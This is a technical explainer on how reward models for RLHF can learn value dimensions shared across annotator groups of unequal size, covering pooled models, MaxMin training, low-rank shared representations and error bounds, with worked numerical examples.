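# Learning reward models from values shared across preference groups

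## How reward models learn from groups of annotators

A reward model is a program that assigns numerical scores to a language model's answers. Developers fit it to human judgements, in which a person usually reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators often disagree, and when they fall into groups of unequal size, the score tends to represent the larger group. One family of methods tries to correct this by learning a set of value dimensions that the groups share, with separate weights for each group.

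Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against that reward model. In early 2023, RLHF drew most of the interest in how language models are trained after their initial training on text. It is now one of several components of that later training, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Its remaining role is largely to improve style and capture what Lambert calls "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify", and one would expect groups of people to differ on both.

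### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as the textbook, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions change and suggesting a check of a recent source. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer. This comparison records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice. The person may have cared about the name, the caveat or the fuller reply, and only many more comparisons can distinguish these reasons.

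Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how scores produce choices. Most preference tuning uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y preferred to y′, given x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, and r is the reward. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If they differ by 1, the higher-reward answer has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every answer would not change any prediction. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

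Developers fit r by making the observed choices as probable as possible. With N comparisons, in each of which y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one, they minimise

Loss(r) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss for a pair is close to zero when the model scores the chosen answer far above the rejected one. It grows roughly in proportion to the gap in scores when the model confidently ranks the rejected answer higher.

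The usual way to build r is to take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a single linear layer that produces one number. The pretrained network then supplies a list of d features for each prompt and answer, written φ(x, y), and the reward is the inner product of those features with a parameter vector θ:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y) = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d

For LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B, two open language models, the feature dimension d is 4,096. If the features stay fixed, fitting the reward is logistic regression on the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers. Developers often train the rest of the network too, which changes the features. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) holds them fixed to simplify the analysis, as does much of the later theory.

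The fitted reward then trains the language model. Write π for the language model and π_ref for the version that existed before this stage. Training looks for the π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the answers that π produces. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved from their starting point, and β sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, the language model can exploit flaws in the reward model by producing answers that score well but are not good. Even with the penalty, a small error in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour, because at the optimum the odds of one answer against another equal their original odds multiplied by e raised to the power of (reward difference)/β. With β at 0.05, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies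 the odds by more than seven.

### One model for everybody

All of this assumes that every choice reflects a single reward r. Suppose instead that the annotators fall into U groups, and that group u has its own reward r_u and supplies N_u of the N comparisons. The groups might be countries, professions, or people who like short answers and people who like long ones. A minority here is a group that supplies a small share of the comparisons, even if it makes up half the population.

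The easiest approach is to ignore the groups and fit one pooled model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the pooled model's predicted probabilities approach the average of the groups' own probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. For example, suppose a majority group provides 90% of the comparisons between two answers and prefers answer y with probability 0.8, while the minority prefers it with probability 0.2. The pooled probability is 0.74, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 1.05 for y. The majority's own lead would be 1.39 and the minority's −1.39. The minority's comparisons slightly reduce y's lead but don't reverse it, so a language model trained on this reward will favour y for everybody.

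A minority can outweigh a majority if its preferences are much stronger. If 80% of annotators preferred y with a probability of only 0.55, and the other 20% preferred it with a probability of 0.02, the average would be 0.44, so the pooled model would favor the minority's choice. The usual claim that a pooled model follows the majority holds when the groups feel about equally strongly, which is the case the literature mostly considers. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) illustrates this case with 60% of annotators wanting direct answers and 40% wanting careful caveats. It adds that the harm accumulates, since a person in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong on all three.

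Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on the distance between the pooled parameters and those of a group whose preferences differ from the other groups'. The bound grows as the group's share shrinks. It holds even with unlimited comparisons, so collecting more data in the same proportions does not close the gap.

They also measured the effect by having GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different stated preferences and varying the mix. With equal numbers, the pooled model predicted the two groups' choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy. Accuracy for the smaller group fell to 48.8% at two to one and 42.0% at ten to one, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The larger group's accuracy at ten to one was 71.6%. The simulated annotators had clear, contrasting instructions, so accuracy may well fall less for real groups. But the failure is also easy to miss, because on a test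 set with the same ten-to-one mix as the training data, these figures give an overall accuracy of about 69%, the same as the balanced model achieved on balanced data. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a more extreme hypothetical case, in which a model reverses the preferences of two equal groups and still matches the population average exactly.

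Released reward models fit some groups better than others. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven open reward models to score the possible answers to opinion-survey questions, converted the scores into a distribution of opinions, and compared it with the answers of different demographic groups. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Prompts that asked for a particular group's view did not correct the pattern. Elle did not trace the cause to the number of annotators from each group, so the results are evidence of unequal fit, but not that averaging causes it.

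Another possible explanation for disagreement is that some annotators are careless. Liu and colleagues describe a common model based on this idea, which multiplies a shared reward by a reliability factor for each annotator. The model can account for people who click at random. But a positive multiplier can only change the scale of the shared reward, not reverse its ranking, so a minority with opposite tastes would look like a group of unreliable annotators.

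### A separate model for each group

If averaging is the problem, the obvious remedy is to stop averaging and fit a separate θ_u to each group's own comparisons. No other group's preferences can then leak in. The price is statistical. Zhu and colleagues show that, under certain regularity conditions, the error of a reward model fitted to n comparisons is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

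C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where C is a constant. For a separate model, n is N_u. Imagine 50,000 comparisons, of which a minority supplied 1%. It has 500 comparisons with which to estimate 4,096 parameters. Leaving out the constant and the small logarithmic term, the bound is about 0.29 for the majority and 2.9 for the minority, ten times as large.

Even this bound understates the problem for the minority's model, because it measures error only along directions in which the compared answers differed. The minority's 500 comparisons can cover at most 500 of the 4,096 directions, and they don't constrain the rest. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, identify this as the main weakness of separate models for small groups. Actual error may be well below this upper bound if only a few directions matter to anyone's preferences.

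Narrower groups describe their members better but worsen the shortage of data. Wu and Bodhwani point out that an estimate for people of a given age, gender and religion may rest on far fewer respondents than an estimate for a gender alone.

A compromise is to start with the pooled model, which is trained on everyone's data, and continue training it on the minority's comparisons. *PAFO* (2026) does this and calls the pooled model "majority-oriented". This gives the minority's model a better starting point than training from scratch, but it starts with the majority's preferences, and only the minority's few comparisons are available to move it away from them.

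### Training for the worst-off group

Good reward models for every group would still not settle what a single language model should do when it has to serve them all. Chakraborty and colleagues took their answer in 2024 from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, on which a society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. Their MaxMin objective picks the language model π that maximises

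min over groups u of { E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

In each round, the procedure estimates the average reward that each group gets from the current language model, then updates the language model to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average. If the annotators' groups are unknown, it first alternates between assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices and refitting the reward models.

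In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. A simulated majority with 80% of the data wanted positive reviews, and a minority with 20% wanted short ones. The model trained on a pooled reward wrote positive but long-winded reviews, while the one trained with MaxMin wrote positive, short ones. A larger experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model. On one dataset, MaxMin answers beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's, against 56.0% and 52.0% for a pooled model trained on an even mix of the two groups' data. This is the fair comparison, because the MaxMin run also drew its simulated users evenly from the two groups. A pooled model trained on a ten-to-one mix scored 55.1% and 45.1%, so comparing MaxMin with that model overstates its advantage. The larger experiment does not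 show how MaxMin performs when one group's data are scarce.

Scarce data ought to matter a good deal, because the objective uses the true r_u and the procedure has only estimates. A bad estimate can make the wrong group appear worst off. Comparisons do not fix the level of a reward, so deciding which group has the lowest one already requires some convention about scale. Even when the right group is identified, a bad estimate can push the language model towards answers that group does not want. When the worst-off group is also small, MaxMin training concentrates on raising the reward given by the least accurate reward model.

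Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. As the minority's share of the data shrank, MaxMin training produced reviews that suited the minority less, and the results fell well short of what the same training achieved with the minority's true reward. The results approached "some form of parity" with the majority only once the minority's share reached about 20%. Chakraborty and colleagues had used that share in the original experiment, which may be why the weakness did not show there.

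The 20% figure may not hold in other settings. It comes from one task with two artificial groups, and Mukherjee and colleagues were arguing for their own method. The error bound also depends on how many comparisons the minority has for each parameter, not on its share of the data, so a much smaller share might be enough in a much larger dataset. The direction of the result is harder to doubt, since it is what one would expect from the bound.

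More comparisons from the minority would help, but developers often cannot get them. Training a separate model for each group keeps the majority's priorities out of the minority's model, but it leaves most of the data unused. In the example of 50,000 comparisons, 49,500 contribute nothing to the minority's model, though many of them must bear on things the minority also cares about. People who like short answers and people who like long ones presumably both want the right name for the president of South Africa. A pooled model uses this shared evidence but also learns the majority's priorities. Can the majority's data improve the minority's model without replacing the minority's values?

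## What it means for groups to share values

Two groups can share values in at least three senses. They can pick the same answer from each pair. They can put similar weights on the same considerations, such as accuracy or length. Or they can judge by the same considerations but disagree about how much each one matters, and even about whether it counts for or against an answer. A majority's comparisons can improve a minority's reward model even when the groups share values only in the third, weakest sense.

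### Verdicts, weights and considerations

Shared verdicts are the easiest to measure. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) uses them to filter PRISM comparisons from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and Mexico. The filter discards a comparison if a general-purpose reward model already predicts the annotator's choice. The paper treats such choices as universal and the rest as showing what is distinctive about the country. The filter kept between a third and a half of the data.

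When Oh and colleagues trained the general model further on those comparisons alone, it predicted only 46.9% of a country's choices on average, which is worse than guessing. Presumably the general model had been wrong about these comparisons, so training on them taught it to reverse its judgements. Training on all the country's data gave 62.1%, and their full method, which also reduces the influence of the sharpest disagreements, reached 62.7%. The judgements that a country shares with everyone else evidently still contain information needed to model its preferences.

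Groups can also agree by coincidence. Suppose that in some dataset the accurate answers are also the short ones. A group that cares only about accuracy and a group that cares only about brevity would agree on every pair in it, but they would disagree when comparing a long, accurate answer with a short, inaccurate one.

Groups with the same weights rank any set of answers the same way. Only the proportions between the weights matter here, since doubling all of a group's weights makes its choices more consistent but doesn't change its rankings. When Mukherjee and colleagues call a trait shared, they mostly mean that its weight is shared, and they expect that weight to be similar in every group. In one of their simulations, on school mathematics problems, both groups put 20% of their weight on a correct answer, while the majority puts the other 80% on brevity and the minority puts it on step-by-step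 elaboration. Elsewhere they justify their method by pointing to prompts and answers on which everyone has the same preference, which are cases of shared verdicts. Their model requires neither shared weights nor shared verdicts.

Groups that share values must at least share considerations, but this doesn't guarantee that they agree on anything. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulation in which artificial annotators all judge answers by the same 13 measurable features, such as length and number of adverbs. Each annotator either likes or dislikes each feature, which allows 8,192 different annotators. Each also has an exact opposite, who dislikes everything the first one likes and chooses the other answer every time.

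Barreto and colleagues then varied how uniform the annotators' tastes were. A pooled model did worse as tastes became more mixed. A model with at least 32 common learned features and separate weights for each person lost almost no accuracy, even when each annotator was as likely to dislike a feature as to like it. Annotators in that condition had nothing systematic in common except the list of features.

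Two groups may use the same word for a consideration without sharing it, however. People in two countries may both value politeness, but if one group finds a blunt answer honest and the other rude, they are scoring answers on different scales. A model would need two dimensions for what both groups call politeness.

### The shared representation

A separate model gives group u its own parameter vector θ_u, with one number for each of the d features of an answer. A shared representation instead builds every group's vector out of the same parts:

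θ_u = B w_u

B is a matrix with d rows and K columns, and it is the same for all groups. Each column, b_k, is a direction in the space of features and represents one value dimension. The vector w_u contains K numbers, the weights that group u puts on those dimensions. The developer chooses K, usually far smaller than d. Substituting this into the reward gives

r_u(x, y) = θ_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 s_1(x, y) + … + w_uK s_K(x, y), where s_k(x, y) = b_k · φ(x, y)

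s_k(x, y) is the answer's score on dimension k. It does not depend on u, so every group gives an answer the same score for accuracy or for brevity, and groups differ only in how much weight they give each dimension. In a neural network, this amounts to one extra linear layer that all groups use, followed by a separate output for each group.

With 4,096 features and five dimensions, each group has five numbers of its own instead of 4,096. The matrix B still has 20,480 entries, but comparisons from every group help to estimate them, which is why accuracy improves for small groups.

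The formula restricts the groups' rewards only if there are fewer dimensions than groups. With as many dimensions as groups, each column of B could be one group's own θ_u, which would amount to a separate model for each group. Barreto and colleagues give the same warning about models with too many features. Mukherjee and colleagues simulated only two groups, with two dimensions for film reviews and 16 for mathematics, so the formula alone did not restrict the groups' rewards in those experiments.

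A small example shows what the formula can represent. Take two dimensions, accuracy and brevity. Group 1 has weights (0.5, 0.5), so it likes answers to be accurate and short. Group 2 has weights (0.5, −0.5), so it cares just as much about accuracy but likes answers to be long. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is, and four answers receive these invented scores:

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Group 1's reward | Group 2's reward |
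|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: names Cyril Ramaphosa, in two sentences | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Q: names Jacob Zuma, in one sentence | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| R: "Cyril Ramaphosa" and nothing more | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| S: names Cyril Ramaphosa, with a page of background | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Both groups prefer P to Q. The reward difference is 1 for group 1 and 2 for group 2, so under the Bradley–Terry model they choose P with probabilities of 73% and 88%. The groups disagree about R and S. Group 1 chooses R with a probability of 88%, and group 2 with a probability of 12%. The same two columns of B account for all four probabilities, and only the sign of one weight differs between the groups.

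These groups agree whenever the gap in accuracy between two answers is larger than the gap in brevity. Their rate of agreement therefore depends on the answers as well as on their values. If the two gaps were unrelated and followed the same distribution, the groups would agree on half of all pairs, as often as if they chose at random, and anyone who only counted verdicts would conclude that they had nothing in common. If the language model improved until it rarely got a fact wrong, the groups would agree less often, even though their values had not changed.

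The example also shows why developers need to know which group made each choice. If the groups supplied equal amounts of data, their opposite weights on brevity would cancel, and a pooled model would learn to reward accuracy and ignore length. Such training would do little to make the network represent length. Barreto and colleagues report a result consistent with this. When they refitted only the last layer of a pooled model to each new annotator, using ten choices, it did no better than the unadapted model. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing between people miss what people differ about, though ten choices are also very few for refitting a whole layer.

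### Three forms of model

The shared representation has two main rivals, and each makes a different assumption about what groups have in common.

The oldest approach gives every group a common vector plus its own deviation, θ_u = θ_0 + δ_u, and keeps the deviation small unless the data justify a large one. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies the standard formula to individual annotators. Written for a group, it is

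estimate for u = ω_u × (u's own estimate) + (1 − ω_u) × (common estimate), where ω_u = τ² / (τ² + V_u)

Here τ² measures how much the true parameters vary between groups, and V_u measures how uncertain the group's own estimate is. A group with plenty of data has a small V_u and mostly keeps its own estimate, while a group with little data gets an estimate close to the common one.

Raj used partial pooling to adjust the slope and offset that convert a reward model's score into a rating from 0 to 100 for each of 1,394 PRISM annotators. This reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.6% compared with one conversion for everybody. Fitting each person separately reduced it by 7.0%, so using other people's data helped a little. This version of partial pooling corrects for how people use a rating scale but not for their disagreements about answers, because a conversion with a positive slope cannot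 change which of two answers scores higher. The model's accuracy at predicting choices therefore stayed at 68.3%.

One could apply the same formula to the whole of θ_u, which would allow rankings to differ between groups. But this would assume that groups have similar weights, which would make the estimates worse for a small group with unusual tastes. Suppose group 1 supplies 90% of the data in the example above, so that the common weight on brevity is about 0.4. Group 2's own estimate is correct, at −0.5, but it is uncertain because the group has few comparisons, with V_u four times τ². Then ω_u is 0.2, and the combined estimate is 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.22. Group 2's reward model would favour short answers, which group 2 dislikes. Enough data from group 2 would correct this, but a minority group by definition supplies little of the data.

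A common subspace, θ_u = B w_u with weights of any sign, does not pull groups towards an average. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a general version, in which the shared scores can be any function of the features and each person's weights can be positive or negative, with a limit on their overall size. The assumption is that everybody's reward lies in the same K-dimensional space, so two groups at opposite ends fit it as well as two groups close together.

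*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea through recommender systems. People's rewards can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. Most cells are empty because each person has compared only a few items. If every row is a weighted sum of the same few basic rows, the filled cells can determine the empty ones. A language model has too many possible answers to list in a table, so Bose and colleagues learn a function that computes the basic rewards for any answer.

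A method can combine a common vector with a common subspace. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from an initial set of parameters and require only the personal changes to lie in a shared subspace. This suits the example well, because the starting point could hold the weight of 0.5 on accuracy, and a single shared dimension, brevity, would cover everything the groups disagree about. On a dataset of preferences between summaries, their method predicted 74.7% of choices with the Llama-3 8B model, against 73.3% for the best earlier method.

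The remaining form describes each person as a mixture of prototypes. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each person non-negative weights on K prototypes that add up to one, so everyone falls somewhere between the prototypes. One version of the method mixes prototype preferences directly, and Bose and colleagues show that it is a special case of their own weighted sum of basic rewards. The other version mixes ideal points. Each prototype is a point in a learned space that represents a perfect answer, and an answer's reward falls as its squared distance from the person's mixed point grows.

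Mixing rewards and mixing ideal points give different results for people who want something in the middle. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes three types of reader, to make a separate point about averaging. For short, medium and long summaries, the first type's rewards are 0, 1 and 4, the second type's are 4, 1 and 0, and the third type's are 0, 1 and 0. An equal mixture of the first two types has rewards of 2, 1 and 2, which puts the medium summary last. No mixture of those two types puts it first, as the third type does. Mixing ideal points can put it first, because the point halfway between "long" and "short" is "medium" in any reasonable space.

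A common subspace can also represent the third type. Weighting the first two types' rewards by −0.5 each and adding 2 to every answer's total gives the third type's rewards of 0, 1 and 0. Adding the constant doesn't change any predictions, so two dimensions are enough for all three types if negative weights are allowed. Otherwise, the third type needs its own prototype.

### Non-negative weights separate "brief" from "long"

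Mukherjee and colleagues use the same restriction as *PAL* and *LoRe*, that a group's weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. An advantage is that the weights can be read as shares, such as 70% positive sentiment and 30% conciseness. But the restriction rules out group 2 in the example, which has a weight of −0.5 on brevity.

The model can still represent group 2's preferences if B has a third column, for length, which is the brevity column with its sign reversed. Group 1's weights become (0.5, 0.5, 0) and group 2's become (0.5, 0, 0.5). B needs a column that favours long answers because no mixture with non-negative weights can favour them if every column is neutral or favours short ones.

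The extra column requires more data. Nothing in the model makes length the opposite of brevity, so it has to learn what a long answer is from group 2's comparisons and what a short answer is from group 1's, although both sets of comparisons concern the same property of the text. If group 2 is the minority, the majority's many choices between longer and shorter answers don't help estimate group 2's length column. With signed weights, both groups would help estimate one column, and the model would need only enough data from the minority to learn that the minority's weight is negative.

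Having too few columns makes this worse. With two columns, fitting both groups exactly requires each column to combine accuracy with a preference about length ("accurate and brief" and "accurate and long"), so accuracy has no column of its own. In the simplest such fit, each column reproduces one group's preferences, and the groups appear to share nothing, even though both value accuracy. The restriction therefore works best for groups that agree on the direction of most considerations and differ in emphasis, which again assumes something about shared weights. It also prevents a group from doubling all its weights, so if one group makes more decisive choices than another, the columns have to account for the difference.

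### Whether the dimensions are values

A column of B can be any direction in the space of features that helps to predict choices. It need not represent what the word "values" suggests, such as honesty, fairness or respect for privacy, and much of the research uses dimensions that nobody would call moral. The two groups of annotators in *PAL*'s experiment on text summaries differ only in whether they like long or short summaries. Barreto and colleagues describe their 13 features as "devoid of inherent valence", and their method still works. Fluency could also be a column. A reward model should probably respect a group's preference for fluent answers, but it would be odd to say that the group shares a moral outlook with everyone else who has that preference.

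Some learned features do look more like values. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model built from many features, each of which GPT-4o labelled after reading the texts that activated it. One label referred to ethical considerations, including privacy and respect, and another to calculation, programming and mathematical reasoning. Both features were associated with answers that people preferred, and the reward model did not need to distinguish values from other features.

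Comparisons alone cannot even determine what the dimensions are. In the example, the columns "accurate and brief" and "accurate and long" would fit the two groups exactly as well as "accuracy" and "brevity", with weights of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). More generally, for any invertible K × K matrix M,

B w_u = (BM)(M⁻¹w_u)

so one can replace the columns of B with mixtures of themselves, adjust the weights to compensate, and leave every prediction unchanged. If signed weights are allowed, the most that the data can identify is the subspace. Restricting the weights to be non-negative removes some of this freedom but not all of it. To get particular dimensions that a person could name, researchers have to add some further criterion.

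In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) subtract the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's for each comparison. They then find the directions, at right angles to each other, along which these differences vary most. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, so a direction that tracks humour may reward or penalise it.

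A more basic problem with calling these directions preferences is that they depend on how the answers differ and hardly at all on which ones people liked, apart from the effect of subtracting the average difference at the start. Reversing an annotator's choice flips the sign of the difference, but a difference and its negative contribute equally to the variation around zero. The method brings in preferences later, when it weights the directions to fit a particular person.

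The resulting directions are hard to label. Among the first 100 that Luo and colleagues extracted with a small Gemma model, one best predicted preferences about humour, with 96% accuracy, and tied for best on user-friendliness, with 80%. Another did best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Since they picked the best of 100 directions for each attribute, and some attributes had fewer than about 100 test examples, a little of the match between directions and attributes is probably luck.

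Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* that what learned components represent is "rarely examined". They studied reward models that contain several small scoring units, called experts, and a router that sets how much weight each expert gets for a given prompt. In an ordinary model, the router weighted the experts nearly equally and their scores largely agreed. Of the 50 prompts that gave each expert its highest weights, an average of 61% belonged to that expert's main category. When the researchers added training penalties for spreading the weight widely and for agreement between experts, the figure rose to 85% and the experts adapted much better to new people's preferences.

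The clearer model was slightly less accurate at predicting choices, however (70.2% against 72.9%), so a reward model can apparently predict well with dimensions that mean very little. The clearer experts also picked out topics, namely academic questions, professional questions, cooking and fiction. This is weaker evidence about shared representations than it may seem, because the router receives only the prompt and had little else to sort by. Dimensions learned from groups who disagree about the same prompts might be different.

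Two groups can put the same weight on length for different reasons. This matters little for predicting their choices, but it matters more when a developer trains a language model on the reward. Suppose one group prefers long answers because they usually explain more. A reward model that puts a positive weight on length will predict that group's choices well, but a language model trained on the reward can then raise its score by padding its answers without explaining more. Another group might put the same weight on length because it takes a long answer as a sign of effort. The two groups would share a dimension, and perhaps a weight, without sharing a value in the ordinary sense. To find that out, someone would have to show both groups long answers that explain nothing and see whether each group still liked them.

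## How one group's comparisons improve another group's model

When groups share a representation, every group's comparisons help estimate the value dimensions, so a minority group needs its own comparisons mainly to estimate how much weight it gives each dimension.

### What each comparison changes

Developers fit the matrix B and all the groups' weights together, using the same loss as for a single reward model:

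Loss(B, w_1, …, w_U) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(w_u · Bᵀz)

The sum runs over all N comparisons, and u is the group that made each one. The vector z = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻) is the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers, so Bᵀz gives the answers' difference on each of the K dimensions.

Suppose training handles one comparison at a time. Let e be 1 minus the probability that the current model gave to the choice the annotator made, so that e is close to 1 when the model confidently predicted the other answer. A small step that reduces the loss changes the parameters in proportion to

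- change in column b_k: e · w_uk · z
- change in weight w_uk: e · (b_k · z)

A comparison from any group can therefore change B, but only group u's comparisons change w_u. A comparison changes each column of B in proportion to the group's weight on that column, so a group that gives brevity zero weight doesn't change the brevity column, however much data it supplies.

Groups with opposite tastes can help each other for the same reason. In the earlier example, group 1 had a weight of 0.5 on brevity and group 2 had −0.5. When group 1 picks the shorter of two equally accurate answers, the step moves the brevity column towards the features of short answers. When group 2 picks the longer answer, z and the weight both change sign, so the step moves the column in the same direction.

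A simpler procedure shows why many groups with poor data can still produce a good B. *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe, 2026) analyses a method that, applied to comparisons, would amount to averaging z within each group and stacking the averages in a table with one row per group. If each group has only a few comparisons, each row is mostly noise. But the noise points in a different direction in each row, while the groups' real preferences all lie in the same K-dimensional subspace. The K directions that account for most of the table's variation are therefore a good estimate of that subspace, even if no single row is a good estimate of its group's preferences.

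Once developers have B, they can freeze it and add a new group by fitting only that group's K weights. This fit is an ordinary logistic regression on K scores instead of thousands of features. Bose and colleagues use this method to add new users.

### Counting parameters

Suppose there are ten groups, 4,096 features and three dimensions.

| | Separate models | Shared representation |
|---|---|---|
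| Parameters fitted to everyone's comparisons | 0 | 12,288 |
| Parameters fitted to one group's comparisons | 4,096 | 3 |
| Total for ten groups | 40,960 | 12,318 |
| Extra parameters for an eleventh group | 4,096 | 3 |

Sharing cuts the total number of parameters by a factor of about 3.3, but it cuts the number that a small group must estimate from its own comparisons by a factor of more than 1,300. With three groups instead of ten, the total would be 12,288 without sharing and 12,297 with it, because sharing doesn't reduce the total when there are as many dimensions as groups.

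### An error with two parts

Park and colleagues turn this count into a guarantee. Their theorem treats each person as a group and gives everyone the same number of comparisons, N_u, although they say that it extends to unequal numbers. Leaving out constants and a small regularisation term, the squared error of group u's reward model is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

K · log(𝒩/δ) / N + (K + log(U/δ)) / N_u

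The error here is the squared difference between the estimated and true reward gaps, averaged over pairs of answers like those in the training data. 𝒩 measures how many meaningfully different sets of reward models the representation allows. The first term is the error in the shared dimensions, which shrinks when any group adds data. The second is the error in the group's weights, which shrinks only when that group adds data.

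The proof first shows that the joint fit's error, averaged over all groups, is at most about log(𝒩/δ)/N. A single group's error can still be much larger than this average. If one of 100 groups had all the error, its error would be 100 times the average. Without further assumptions, Park and colleagues' bound for an individual does not improve as more people join.

To rule this out, they assume that the groups' weights, taken together, span all K dimensions well (the diversity condition), and that any two representations that fit the groups equally well are rotations of each other. A low average error then implies that the dimensions are accurate for everybody, though this step adds the extra factor K to the first term. With accurate dimensions, finding a group's weights is a regression with K unknowns, which produces the second term.

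Park and colleagues' theorem is about the language model trained on the reward. That model's true reward falls short of a target model's by at most the square root of the error bound multiplied by a coverage factor, which is large if the target model's answers are unlike the ones annotators compared. The theorem also requires cautious training, which maximises reward under the least favourable reward model consistent with the data. Park and colleagues left this step out of their experiments.

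The constants are too large for the bound to predict actual errors. If true rewards lie between −1 and 1, the constant multiplying the first term can reach about 8,200 under Park and colleagues' definitions, and the one multiplying the second can reach about 90. Both grow exponentially with the range of rewards. The bound is more useful for showing how the error changes with the amount of data and who supplies it.

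It also assumes that developers find the best joint fit, which is not guaranteed. The loss depends on the product of two unknowns, B and w_u, so it is not bowl-shaped like the loss in ordinary logistic regression. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) reports that whether such problems can be solved is largely an open question, even when the representation is linear.

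### What a group's own data must still do

A minority group needs some data of its own, however much the majority supplies. Park and colleagues prove that, for K above 6 and a sufficiently large N_u, no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a constant times √(K/N_u). The square of this rate, K/N_u, is of the same order as the error in the group's weights. The lower bound would apply even if the dimensions were known perfectly, because other groups' choices contain no information about how much this group cares about each dimension.

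The match is not exact when the representation is the linear matrix B. In that case, log 𝒩 is roughly (d + U)K, and the first term of the upper bound becomes

(d + U)K² / N = dK²/N + K²/N_u

since N = U · N_u. The K²/N_u part remains however many groups join, because each new group brings K more weights to estimate. It is K times the lower bound, or √K times after taking the square root, which is a factor of about 2.2 for five dimensions. Park and colleagues note that earlier theory had the same gap and leave closing it to future work.

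A newcomer who reuses a frozen B gets almost the same guarantee, with log(1/δ) in place of log(U/δ). This assumes the newcomer's reward is also a weighted sum of the existing dimensions. The newcomer's comparisons reduce only the error in the weights, so any error caused by an inaccurate B will remain however many comparisons the newcomer provides, unless developers unfreeze B.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) provides some evidence that other people's data help newcomers. Showing random pairs of answers causes some avoidable loss, and a method's score is how much of that loss it removes. On three sets of new students asking about new topics, the paper's method scored between 44 and 48. With learning across users switched off, it scored between 27 and 30. A method that pooled everyone's data and ignored the differences between people scored 17, 32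 and 34, so it beat the version without learning across users on two of the three sets.

### A worked example

Niu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Shared Representations*, derive a sharper rate. They allow groups of unequal size and require as few as two observations from each. If every dimension is well represented in the data, the squared error for a group that joins with N_u observations is of the order

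dK/N + UdK²/N² + K/N_u

The main result concerns numerical outcomes, but the upper bound on the error in the dimensions extends to logistic models, including the Bradley–Terry model, when the features are normally distributed.

Suppose there are 1,000 features, five dimensions and 100 groups, and each group supplies 1,000 comparisons, for a total of 100,000. The figures below are rough orders of magnitude, with every constant set to 1 and logarithms left out.

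| Method | Error in the dimensions | Error in the group's weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model, d/N_u | – | – | 1 |
| Shared, by Niu and colleagues' rate | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.055 |
| Shared, by Park and colleagues' bound | 0.275 | 0.005 | 0.28 |

A separate model would need about 18,000 comparisons from the group to reach an error of 0.055, so sharing reduces each group's error as much as roughly 17,000 additional comparisons would. Even Park and colleagues' looser bound gives an error less than a third of the separate model's.

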